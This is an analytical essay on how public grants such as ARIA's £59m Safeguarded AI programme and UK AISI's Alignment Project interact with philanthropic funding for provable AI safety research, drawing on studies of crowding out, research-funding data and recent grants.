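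This also helps explain why reviewers of the same research can sound so different. IZA concludes that crowding out exists but is far from complete, and that governments shouldn't worry too much about it. That is reasonable if the question is whether donors resent or copy the government. A charity's finance director has more reason to worry, because they want to know how much private money will come in after a grant. De Wit and colleagues think looking for a single rate of crowding out isn't very useful, because the answer depends on the country, the type of charity and what donors know.

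One experiment in the IZA review suggests that the rate of crowding out also changes as a cause receives more money. Participants had $40 and could add to a foundation's gift of books for a child whose home had been damaged by fire. When the foundation gave only a little and then increased its gift, participants cut theirs by the same amount. When it already gave a lot, they cut theirs by less than the increase, perhaps because the people still giving did so for the warm glow. Public money could therefore crowd out private giving the most when a field is small.

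### What carries over to a handful of expert funders

Philanthropists who fund provable safety resemble the donor in the theory more than most of the public does. They can easily find out what ARIA funds, and many try to make whichever grant does the most good. Coefficient Giving tries to do this by holding all its causes to the same bar, and GiveWell by estimating displacement. These funders should be more likely than the public to withdraw when the government pays, and the evidence from Canadian foundations suggests that they do.

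Foundations pay no tax in many countries, so ARIA's spending doesn't make them poorer. The last row of the earlier table shows that this makes little difference. If a foundation would put a share $s$ of any extra money into proofs, and ARIA spends a pound on proofs that the foundation would have been happy to buy, the foundation cuts its own spending on them by

$$1 - s$$

pounds, as long as it was spending at least that much. A general AI safety funder with $s$ at 0.1 would move 90p to other work. A foundation that can fund only formal methods has $s$ at 1, so it would cut nothing and pay for more proofs instead. The same £59m could therefore lead one foundation to leave the field and have no effect on another's budget for it.

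The formula applies only if the foundation sees ARIA's work as a substitute for its own. The lottery results fit this, because charities lost little or no other income when the grant paid for something new.

The fundraising effect could carry over to verification teams as fewer grant proposals. A team of three with £2.75m from ARIA until late 2027 has little reason to spend weeks on an application to a foundation. If enough teams stop applying, foundations will see fewer good proposals and may wrongly conclude that the field has no room for more funding. A foundation could check by approaching teams directly.

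Government grants probably matter less as a signal to experts, as seems to be the case for the Canadian foundations. They could matter more to new donors, such as employees of AI companies who have money to give but don't know much about formal methods. These donors might take ARIA's support for a team as evidence that the team is good, while an experienced funder might take it as a reason to fund something else. ARIA may also have discouraged some new donors when it cancelled its largest award.

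Some evidence suggests that philanthropy can also displace public money, as a foundation's grants might displace ARIA's. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies of American higher education which found that private donations led governments to reduce their subsidies.

These studies measure how a charity's own donations change when its own grant grows, so their percentages should not be multiplied by ARIA's £59m. The charities studied also had substantial private income to lose. The American ones received an average of $787,000 a year in donations. A new research team with no private donors could lose only gifts it might have attracted later. At a rate of 75%, ARIA's £59m would have reduced philanthropic giving by £44m. Philanthropists have given about £37m to LawZero and the AI for Math Fund combined, so without ARIA they would have had to give about £81m, more than twice as much, which is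 hard to believe in such a young field.

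## When governments fund research, do other research funders follow or leave?

Charities often lose private income after a government grant, but American university departments that get more federal research money also tend to get more from foundations. The increase is only about 4 cents per extra federal dollar, and the federal money may not be the cause. When a government cuts research funding, companies replace part of the loss, but they pay for different work.

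### Departments that win federal money also win foundation money

The closest evidence comes from an annual survey in which US universities report their research spending by field and source. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) used this survey in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* to follow 3,460 departments at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014, treating each field at a university as roughly one department. On average, a 1% rise in a department's federal funding went with a 0.411% rise in its funding from nonprofits, which include foundations.

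A department that hires a star professor may win more money from all its funders, so a simple comparison could mislead. Lanahan and colleagues looked at changes within each department, which removes lasting differences such as prestige. They also used each department's funding levels in earlier years as an instrument to predict the current change in its federal money.

This method assumes that past federal funding affects today's foundation money only through today's federal funding, which is doubtful. The star professor might bring in both kinds of money for years, and a lab's old federal grant might lead to a famous result that attracts a foundation after the grant ends. The model's 61 instruments failed a standard validity test. The test is weak with so many instruments, as the researchers point out. They say they do not claim to have estimated a causal effect, but they also write that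 federal money plays a role in "inducing" other investment.

Another problem is that departments had no foundation money in about 30% of the observations. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers counted each zero as $1. A department that wins its first $100,000 from a foundation then appears to have multiplied its foundation funding by 100,000, while one that goes from $1m to $2m has doubled it. The 0.411 therefore depends heavily on whether departments get any foundation money, and would probably have been different if the researchers had counted each zero as $1,000.

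The results also vary by field. In mathematics and computing, the fields closest to provable safety, the link between federal and nonprofit funding was not consistent across the study's models. But among departments in the top quarter for research spending, the link was the strongest in the study, with nonprofit funding rising 1.06% for each 1% increase in federal funding.

### Four cents per federal dollar

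Foundations pay for much less university research than the federal government does, so a 0.411% rise in their funding is a small sum. NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), from the US government's science statistics office, puts federal funding at $64.7bn, or 55% of the total, and nonprofit funding at $6.7bn, or 5.7%. Multiplying the elasticity by the ratio of the two gives the extra nonprofit money per federal dollar:

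$$0.411 \times \frac{6.7}{64.7} \approx 0.043$$

The same calculation works for the other funders in the study. The rates in the last column combine elasticities from 2010–14 with spending from 2024, and neither source gives these rates.

| Funder | Rise for each 1% of federal funding | Spending as a share of federal spending | Extra money per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 0.411% | 10.4% | 4.3 cents |
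| Industry | 0.468% | 9.8% | 4.6 cents |
| State and local government | 0.217% | 9.4% | 2.0 cents |

Together these come to about 11 cents. Even the 1.06% for top mathematics and computing departments means only about 5 cents per dollar if those departments have the same mix of funders as their fields nationally, though Lanahan and colleagues call it "over a 1:1 return". Foundation money rises by about the same percentage as federal money, but from a far lower base.

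National totals show little sign that foundations follow the government closely. Federal and nonprofit funding both grew by about 70% between 2014 and 2024, but at different times. Federal funding grew by 17% in the first five years and 45% in the next five, while nonprofit funding grew by 43% and then 17%. Between 2023 and 2024 federal funding rose by $5.0bn, which at the 0.411 rate would correspond to about $230m more from nonprofits, but NCSES reports an increase of $16m. One year is weak evidence, but foundations evidently have their own reasons for giving more or less.

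At 4.3 cents per dollar, ARIA's £59m would have drawn in about £2.5m, less than its average cybersecurity award. Even that estimate goes beyond the evidence, because the study covers departments that had federal money every year, whereas public funding for provable safety grew from almost nothing. The true effect could also be zero or negative. In Payne's study of charities, government grants appeared harmless until better methods found evidence of crowding out, and the same could happen here.

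### Do foundations fill gaps?

If foundations filled the gaps that governments leave, their grants would go to different fields. Murray (2013), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, compared federal funding with gifts of more than $10m to the 50 universities that spend the most on research:

| Field | Share of federal funding (2008) | Share of large gifts (2005–11) |
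|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35% | 57% |
| Life sciences | 26% | 15% |
| Engineering and architecture | 15% | 12% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computing | 14% | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 6% | 4% |
| Social sciences | 5% | 8% |

Medicine already got more federal money than any other field, and large donors favoured it even more strongly. Translational research, which is meant to turn knowledge into treatments and other practical uses, got 73% of the large gifts and 56% of the federal money. Murray concludes that most science donors add to well-funded fields and few look for gaps.

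That conclusion is reasonable for broad fields, but it doesn't show that donors follow the government. Donors and politicians may both care about cancer without paying attention to each other. A comparison this coarse also misses funding gaps within a field. The Gates Foundation greatly increased the low funding for malaria research, but in these statistics its grants would just look like more money for medicine.

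Donors have also stepped in when a government withdrew. After the US government restricted funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, Harvard scientists raised more than $40m from wealthy individuals. In 2008 the state of California and the federal government both cut their support for an observatory that searches for signals from other civilisations. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who had helped pay for its telescope, gave more. In both cases the funding gap was obvious, and some of the donors already cared about the work.

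Murray is also the source of a widely repeated claim that philanthropy supplies almost 30% of research funds at leading US universities. Nearly two-thirds of that is money universities report as their own, which Murray attributes to gifts and endowments. But universities also get income from tuition, hospitals and state governments, and they report their own contributions inconsistently. According to *Fully Accounting for America's Research Investments* (Wigginton, 2026), the University of Michigan reported paying for 35% of its research itself and the University of Washington only 7%, although both are large public universities with medical schools. The 5.7% from nonprofits is a safer figure for what foundations and charities give directly.

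*Funding CRISPR* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues, 2022) sorted papers on CRISPR into those that studied it as a natural immune system in bacteria and those that developed it as a gene-editing technology. Government agencies funded both kinds of research. Three of the four largest philanthropic funders, including the Gates Foundation, concentrated on the technology. The exception was the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports scientists with fewer conditions on what they study.

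The researchers also mapped who funded the most-cited papers at two groups of universities. At Harvard, MIT and the Broad Institute, 97 of the 111 papers developed the technology, and 16 philanthropic funders had supported at least three papers each. At the University of California, where half of the 117 papers were about the biology, only five philanthropic funders had supported that many. Many foundations supported the same scientist, Feng Zhang, whose work the National Institutes of Health was already funding. But the data come from acknowledgements, which don't show how much each funder paid or whether the work would have happened without that funder.

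Foundations describe their role differently. At a forum in May 2026, speakers from several of them said they take early risks on ideas that governments later expand (Universities Research Association, *The Role of Philanthropic Investment in University Research*, 2026). One example was a compact X-ray laser at Arizona State University, which donors funded until it showed enough promise to win federal money. Both accounts can be true, because the speakers included foundations that specialise in basic physics, while the large gifts in Murray's data went mainly to medicine. A funder's aims seem to matter more than whether its money is public or private.

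If funding for provable safety followed the CRISPR pattern, foundations would give more money to applying proof tools that already work than to the mathematics behind them. ARIA's small theory grants, such as those for applying category theory to probability, seem to fund the kind of work that many foundations leave to governments.

### What happens when the government cuts back

In 2004 the US defence agency DARPA cut its budget for university computer science from $214m to $123m. One of the government's reasons was that companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues use this example in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* to introduce the question of whether company funding can replace government funding.

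They followed researchers at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017, using records of every grant and everyone paid from it. They looked for narrow fields, such as research on cardiovascular disease, in which total federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. They then compared people who depended on those fields with people whose fields had no such cut. The two groups had followed similar trends before the cuts. The effects were stronger for researchers whose grants were at least two years old, who were more likely to need new money. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the survey of departments.

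After a cut, a researcher's total funding fell by 14%. Companies made up part of the loss. Their funding rose by 29% in fields that usually had some, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Funding from all other sources together, which should include foundations, did not rise, so foundations seem to have made up little or none of the loss.

The research changed more than the budgets did:

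| Outcome for the average researcher | Change after a federal cut |
|---|---|
| Total funding | Down 14% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Publications on basic research | Down 26% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80%, from around 0.2% a year |

Most of the extra patents were seldom cited by later inventors. Companies came to own more of the patents, and in over 40% of the cases where a company owned one, that company had funded the research. Babina and colleagues think contracts explain much of this. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company, while corporate sponsors often claim broad rights over the results.

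The fall in total publications is less certain than the fall in basic research, because it loses statistical significance under some reasonable assumptions about how researchers' results are related. The study also counted papers in a biomedical database, so it is less informative about computing. But sudden increases in federal funding had roughly the opposite effects, raising publications and reducing patents. Those estimates are noisier because there were only 27 such increases.

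The two American studies appear to disagree about industry funding. Lanahan and colleagues found that it rises with federal funding, while Babina and colleagues found that it rises when federal funding falls. These findings could both be true, because a growing department can attract every kind of funder even if one of its researchers turns to a company after losing a federal grant. The Babina study is more useful for predicting what happens when a public programme ends, because it examines cuts.

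Those cuts were temporary. Gross's *Retreating from Science* examines a lasting one, in which US military funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities ended up with fewer scientists, new PhDs and research results. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Any replacement money from other funders wasn't enough to keep the research at its old level.

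### Foundations and the US cuts of 2025–26

The latest federal cuts should eventually provide a larger test, but the national survey data stop in June 2024, before the cuts began. Speakers from the Simons Foundation and Research Corporation for Science Advancement told the May 2026 forum that philanthropy complements federal money but can't replace it. The Universities Research Association's report gives no total for any extra grants foundations made in response to the cuts.

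A 10% cut in federal funding for university research would remove about $6.5bn a year, so nonprofits would have to nearly double the $6.7bn they spend to replace it. Agarwal, in *Universities Are the Second‑Largest Funders of Research*, argues that universities can't fill such a gap either, because they already spend $30.2bn a year. The sums are hard to dispute, though Agarwal works for an association of research universities, which has an interest in keeping federal money.

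State agencies spent about $3.5bn on research and development in the 2025 financial year, according to early figures in SSTI's *Useful Stats*. That was 1.3% more than the year before after inflation, even though federal support for that spending fell by 3.1%. States didn't cut their research spending along with the federal government, but the increase was tiny compared with what universities could lose.

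Foundations' habits also make a quick response unlikely. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used tax records to trace nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions. Of the funders who gave to an institution one year, 69% gave to it again the next. After seven years in a row, the chance of another grant was nearly 90%, and the typical amount had hardly changed. Many of these grants were for teaching or buildings, but the pattern was similar for research grants.

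A foundation that has promised most of its budget to the same recipients has little left for researchers who have just lost a federal grant. Those researchers also face more competition. Arizona State University told the forum that many more of its academics were seeking philanthropic money. The Heising-Simons Foundation said it funds science mainly by invitation.

### If a public programme for provable safety ended

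Provable safety, unlike American university research, gets little enough public money that philanthropists could afford to replace it. The US government spends nearly ten times as much on university research as nonprofits do, whereas ARIA's £59m is only about 1.6 times the £37m that philanthropists have given to LawZero and the AI for Math Fund. ARIA's funding comes to about £17m a year over roughly three and a half years, less than the £23m or so that donors gave to launch LawZero.

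It is less clear whether they would choose to. The stem-cell and telescope cases suggest that donors step in when they already care about the work and can see that the government has stopped funding it. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027, so funders have time to prepare. But the tax records suggest that teams with an existing foundation grant are much more likely to get a new one than teams that have relied entirely on ARIA. This is probably partly because foundations pick strong teams in the first place. AI safety funders may also move faster than older foundations, since many focus on a few urgent problems rather than a long list of regular recipients.

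Companies might step in before foundations do, as they did in the study of federal cuts. They have good reason to pay for proofs about their own software, but less reason to maintain free tools that competitors can use or to work out what a power-grid controller must do to be safe. A company might also keep the tools it funds private, while much of what ARIA hopes to achieve depends on other people building on open-source tools.

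Total spending could therefore change little while the mix of work it funds changes a lot. Suppose a field spends £12m a year on open tools for certifying AI systems and £8m on verifying commercial software. A public programme that provides £6m of the open-tools funding then ends, and companies respond by spending £4m more on verifying their own software. Total spending falls by only 10%, from £20m to £18m, but spending on open tools falls by half.

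## Has public money drawn philanthropic money into this field or pushed it away?

Companies and philanthropists have added money to a British public fund for alignment research, and Coefficient Giving has given $160m to a new non-profit whose founders include people who ran that fund. Public money probably helped attract the private money in both cases, but some of that private money might have gone to AI safety anyway. Neither case involves ARIA's £59m programme, and no philanthropic funder appears to have said publicly that ARIA's money made it give more or less to guaranteed-safe AI.

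### Who paid for the Alignment Project's growth

The Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant fund, has had both public and private backers from the start. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15m and partners including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and ARIA, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government invited others to join, and by February 2026 the fund had £27m.

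The company OpenAI gave £5.6m of the extra £12m, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so philanthropy can account for at most £6.4m. It probably accounts for much less, because the other new partners include Microsoft, part of the Australian government and a venture capital firm, as well as two philanthropic organisations, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Renaissance Philanthropy. UK AISI didn't say how much each of these partners gave. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant and may not have contributed any money of its own.

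The partners share a review process more than they share money. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI researchers first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. They shortlisted 101 of more than 800, and each shortlisted team then worked with a UK AISI researcher to improve its plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. Individual funders could add their own scoring, and only some accepted applications from companies.

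This saves each funder from finding and judging hundreds of proposals. Funders should also be less likely to wait for each other, because they can discuss the same shortlist. Partners' money may also have paid for longer projects. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund in general, but it didn't always keep to the shorter limit. For example, the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, has two years of funding from UK AISI's parent department to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

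OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's £5.6m grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund could support. The fund's 60 awards average £450,000, so the grant would pay for about 12 of them. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the fund was short of money. On 27 November 2025 Irving (2025), then UK AISI's chief scientist, appealed for funders on social media because he had about 100 very promising applications and a gap of £13–17m. UK AISI would have had little reason to appeal to outsiders if it had expected the Treasury to fill the gap.

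Even so, the field may have gained fewer than the 12 projects that OpenAI's money added to the fund. OpenAI wanted to support research outside AI companies, and it chose UK AISI partly because UK AISI already had a grantmaking process and a large pool of reviewed proposals. Without that process and pool, OpenAI might have given the money directly to universities, or it might have decided that finding good projects was too much work. If it would otherwise have spent half of the £5.6m on other alignment research outside AI companies, the public fund attracted only £2.8m of new money from OpenAI.

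### How much of the fund pays for theory

When UK AISI announced the 60 projects, it did not say what share was formal or theoretical. In statements UK AISI published, two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise the fund for seeking provable guarantees. But applicants who asked whether the fund preferred theory or experiments were told it had no preference.

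The projects that UK AISI and the recipients describe mix theoretical and experimental work. According to his department, Stanford MS&E, Ben Van Roy will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI system. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the economics of incentives to controlling AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and they will also test it in practice. The ELLIS project on test awareness seems to be mainly experimental. Unlike ARIA's original programme, none of the four sets out to certify a particular AI system.

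The fund therefore spends at most its full £27m on theory. If half went to theory, that would be £13.5m.

UK AISI's choice of topics probably limited displacement. It says it deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. If it was right, philanthropists were funding little of this work before the fund began, so they had few grants to withdraw.

### Open Philanthropy's $5m for an American programme

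Philanthropists were helping pay for a public programme on AI safety guarantees before ARIA launched Safeguarded AI. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures invited proposals for systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". NSF planned to award $20m over two years to about 18 projects (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. If this was the only private contribution, philanthropy paid for a quarter of the planned programme.

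The philanthropists had little control over how NSF spent the money. NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners, while its partners could only observe and read unattributed reviews. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal. NSF also barred applicants from promising extra money from other sources, whereas ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award required outside funding.

NSF's programme was closer to provable safety than much of the Alignment Project is. Applicants had to state what safety meant for their whole system, list the assumptions under which it would hold and provide a way to check it. They could support their claims with experiments as well as proofs, because NSF thought verifying a learning system for every possible input might be impossible. NSF excluded research on defending these systems against attackers, so the programme would have overlapped little with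 ARIA's later cybersecurity projects.

In 2023, NSF announced $10.9m for 11 projects. One, at the University of Pennsylvania, aimed to provide precise mathematical guarantees for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Another, at Harvard, sought theoretical assurances that generative AI would behave as intended. A third, at the University of Virginia, would test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, which could uncover failures but not prove that none remained.

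NSF set a second deadline in January 2024 for the remaining money and has since archived the programme. The $10.9m covers only the awards NSF announced in 2023, so it may not be the programme's final cost.

It is unclear which funder attracted the other. NSF may have planned the programme anyway, in which case Open Philanthropy's $5m paid for about five more projects. Or NSF may have responded to the offer of $5m by spending $15m on AI safety that would otherwise have gone to other science. Using the earlier values of 10 units of good per dollar spent on safety research and 0.5 per dollar spent on other science, each philanthropic dollar produced 10 units in the first case and 38.5 in the second. NSF says only that the programme builds on the partners' "joint goals", which is consistent with both.

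### From the AI Security Institute to Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus launched a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to AI alignment. The founders, who later renamed the non-profit Resolution, include Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues from UK AISI, and four people from Timaeus. They hoped to raise an initial $100–150m.

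They raised more than that from a single funder, Coefficient Giving, which promised $108m, plus another $52m that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The money will pay for computing and for researchers, engineers and operations staff, at salaries well above the norm for non-profits. Resolution plans to use AI heavily in its own research but won't do large training runs. A small part of the $108m is for grants to other alignment researchers and shared services.

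This one grant shifts the balance of funding towards philanthropy. At $1.30 to the pound, the $108m is worth about £83m, more than ARIA's whole £59m programme. The broadest earlier estimate for the field, which excluded general safety and security money, put the public share at 79%. Adding Resolution's $108m lowers that share to 53%, or to 46% if the full $160m is counted.

But the money doesn't pay for ARIA's agenda of verifying particular systems. Resolution wants better reasons to expect AI systems that behave well in training to behave well elsewhere. Some of its work concerns asymptotic guarantees, under which a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough training time and data.

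Resolution doesn't expect to prove such guarantees for neural networks. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It also plans to study how neural networks learn, how AI systems could supervise each other and what determines a model's character. Its founders think each approach will probably fail on its own, so they want to pursue many at once. A donor who wants a verified grid controller should not count any of the $160m as funding for it.

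### Why the founders left government

Irving doesn't seem to have left because of problems at UK AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives family reasons and a move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He calls the job his favourite so far, says that friction with the rest of government has in many ways fallen, and planned to stay on as an adviser. In their joint announcement, the founders say they didn't join an AI company because they want to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proves too hard, and because they think company research has narrowed to too few approaches. Neither document explains why the other UK AISI researchers left government.

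Public money probably made Resolution more likely, even though the government has put no money into it. Coefficient Giving might have funded Irving even without UK AISI. He had already worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, and Resolution cites that record as a reason good theorists will want to work there. But his time at UK AISI seems to have affected what he did next. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take" and sees far more scope for independent research. The founders also say that working together while at UK AISI and Timaeus was one of the main reasons they joined forces.

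The departures from UK AISI's alignment team may have disrupted the government's own grants. In early 2026, UK AISI told researchers in *Our priority research areas* that the Alignment Project would reopen in the summer. By August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI gave no reason for the change, but Resolution says the alignment team ran the fund.

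If philanthropic money did cause the cancellation, it displaced public money. A second round as large as the first would have been worth £27m, about a third of Resolution's £83m base grant. The government could still spend its share on other alignment research, especially now that UK AISI is due to receive another £120m, but the private partners might not contribute to a different programme.

### What funders have said about ARIA

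The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars are a good place to look for funders' reactions to ARIA, because they promote the approach that Safeguarded AI began with. The monthly online seminars for researchers began in April 2024 and usually have 15–25 live viewers. For 2026, the organiser, Orpheus Lummis, asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund for $10,000 to keep the seminars monthly, or $30,000 to add a debate, networking events and a website.

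When Lummis made the request, the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars had raised no money in the previous 12 months. Their only earlier grant was $6,000 from the philanthropic Long-Term Future Fund, which covered six months in 2024. Lummis said in an earlier appeal, *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events*, that most of Horizon Events' work in 2024 was self-funded.

In comments on the two requests, supporters praised the speakers, the organiser and the chance to meet collaborators, and one thought the AI safety community neglected guaranteed-safe AI. None mentioned ARIA, either as a reason to give or as a reason not to.

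The one known grant came in the year Safeguarded AI began, and nothing followed in 2025, but this timing doesn't establish that ARIA caused the lack of donations. Small event series often struggle to raise money, and a fund with many applicants could have stopped supporting this one for other reasons. The full $30,000 is only about 0.04% of ARIA's £59m, but a donor would have been wrong to assume that a public programme of that size would cover the field's seminars.

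The lack of statements from funders saying that ARIA displaced them is only weak evidence that it didn't. Foundations usually announce only the grants they make, and people who choose not to give rarely explain why. Suppose a donor thinks there's a 50% chance that ARIA displaced some philanthropy, and a 20% chance that somebody would have said so publicly if it had. Finding no such statement should lower the donor's estimate only to 44%.

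Philanthropists' silence about ARIA is slightly stronger evidence against its having attracted them than against its having pushed them away. A funder who follows a government into a field has less reason to keep quiet about it, and OpenAI gave UK AISI's review process as a reason for its grant. The closest similar statement about ARIA came from ARIA's own Nora Ammann, who said when the Alignment Project launched that its mathematical work would complement Safeguarded AI. That explains why one public body supported another's fund, but it isn't evidence about philanthropists' decisions.

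### Signal, training ground or AI progress?

Public money may have attracted private funders to the Alignment Project by signalling that the field was worth supporting, or by paying for a review process they could share. The review process seems more important for OpenAI, which employs its own alignment researchers and already knew the problem was serious. The signal might have mattered more to funders with less expertise. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the launch an endorsement of the problem's legitimacy and urgency, but that was a journalist's view rather than a donor's.

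Neither explanation fits Resolution as well. Coefficient Giving had funded AI safety for years, so it would have learned little from a British grant programme about whether the field mattered, and it did not use the Alignment Project's review process to choose Resolution. UK AISI's main contribution was to employ some of the founders while they developed their ideas and got to know Timaeus. Public spending can't easily explain the size of the grant either. In the United States, each dollar of federal research money is associated with about 4 cents of extra foundation money. Even at ten times that rate, the Alignment Project's £27m would have attracted only about £11m, or 9% of Resolution's full grant.

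AI progress could have caused much of the increase in both public and private funding. Resolution's founders say they acted in 2026 because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and frontier models had begun to make progress in mathematical research. OpenAI says alignment research has to keep pace with more capable AI. Philanthropists' budgets were growing at the same time. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12m on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Resolution's grant is 13 times that, though it will probably last for several years.

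Public and philanthropic funding for AI safety rose together in the Alignment Project and Resolution, but AI progress doesn't always move public and private money in the same direction. It also led ARIA to cancel its machine-learning award, which released any outside funders who had promised to contribute.

These cases are also easy to find because the private funders announced their contributions. A foundation that saw ARIA's £59m and chose another cause would have had nothing to announce. There is no similar field without public money for comparison, so we can't use these cases to estimate how much philanthropic money each public pound attracts or displaces. They do make it unlikely that public funding drives all philanthropists away from theory-led alignment research.

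In ARIA's part of the field, even the pattern of grants is ambiguous. Resolution's full grant is about four and a half times the size of the Alignment Project, while LawZero, the largest philanthropic project that resembles ARIA's original gatekeeper, started with $30m. Philanthropists may have chosen theory because ARIA was already paying for verification, which would be displacement, but they may also find theory more promising or have received no comparable proposal from a verification team. Coefficient Giving has funded the formal-verification start-up Theorem, so at least one large philanthropic funder hasn't left verification entirely to the state.

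## Is provable safety short of money, or of people and unmet need?

Provable safety seems to lack people who can write and check specifications more than it lacks money for proofs. Investors have put about five times ARIA's £59m into companies that automate proofs, and AI has made many proofs far cheaper to write. But funders of theory-led alignment research have probably turned away good proposals for lack of money, and few customers would pay for a public model of a power grid or an independent safety case for an AI system.

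### When a grant pays more for the same work

Most research spending goes on salaries. If a field has few specialists and new ones take years to train, extra money may raise pay without producing much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in US survey data that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research spending achieves might be 30–50% too high. If so, a $1m grant buys only as much research as $670,000–$770,000 would have at the old rates of pay.

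Postrel notes in *rerouting the pork barrel* that mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise. That makes defence money a more likely cause. Even computer manufacturers that received no federal money had to pay their electrical engineers more. In the same way, ARIA's spending could make proof engineers more expensive for a foundation to hire.

How much of a grant disappears into pay depends on how easily new people can join the field. Suppose each 1% rise in pay brings in $\epsilon$% more skilled work. The share of extra salary spending that buys more work is then about

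$$\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 4, because software engineers can easily switch to verification, 80p of each extra pound buys more work. If $\epsilon$ is 0.25, only 20p does.

Higher pay can eventually attract more people, but that may take a long time. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covered part of companies' research wages. A 10% increase in the share it covered (from 20% to 22%, for example) raised those wages by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. If many new researchers had arrived, the long-run effect should have been smaller than the short-run one.

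However, a pay rise after a grant doesn't prove that specialists are scarce. Howell and Brown (*Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, 2020) compared small American firms that won research grants with similar applicants that didn't. Pay rose at the winning firms, but the gains went to existing employees, which looks more like firms sharing a windfall than bidding for scarce recruits.

In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) argued that the US government had paid for more research without checking whether universities would train enough people to do it. A funder of provable safety could make the same mistake, especially in a programme as short as Safeguarded AI, which will end before a student who started a doctorate in 2026 could finish.

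AI may already be making proof writers less scarce. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes using AI to help prove a sizeable theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, without having used Lean before. Donaldson is a computer scientist at Imperial College London with many years in formal methods, so a beginner might struggle more. Donaldson also expects AI to leave the field with fewer deep experts and many more people who know enough to be effective. If so, money for routine proofs would buy more work, while the remaining experts' pay could keep rising.

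If Resolution's high salaries draw staff from AI companies, alignment research outside those companies gains people. If they draw staff from university groups that ARIA or UK AISI already funds, much of the gain is only a transfer from those groups.

### Good proposals without money, and money without a team

Funders' calls for proposals are mixed evidence of how much more money the field can use. Dalrymple expected nobody to win ARIA's £18m machine-learning award, but gave AI progress as the reason, not the quality of the applicants. The interview also doesn't include the number of teams that had applied, so Dalrymple's expectation is weak evidence of a shortage of capable teams.

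The terms of the award would also have put off many capable researchers. Besides providing a secure non-profit and outside funding, applicants had to answer ARIA's questions about governance, finance and hiring. They had up to 40 pages for these answers but only ten for the technical ones, and the call was open for just over three months. The expected lack of a winner therefore suggests that few teams could found such an institution on those terms, but it is weak evidence of how many could use £500,000 to verify a controller.

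UK AISI's Alignment Project offered smaller grants and had far more applicants than it could fund. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 8% of the total. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the average award of £450,000 would have cost about £18m.

That £18m is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the good work it turned away, because expert reviewers may have found serious faults in some of the 41 proposals, and other funders may since have paid for some of the rest. But Irving's public appeal for another £13–17m suggests that money was a constraint. Much of this work has nothing to do with proofs. If half of the 41 proposals were theoretical, the unfunded theory would have cost about £9m.

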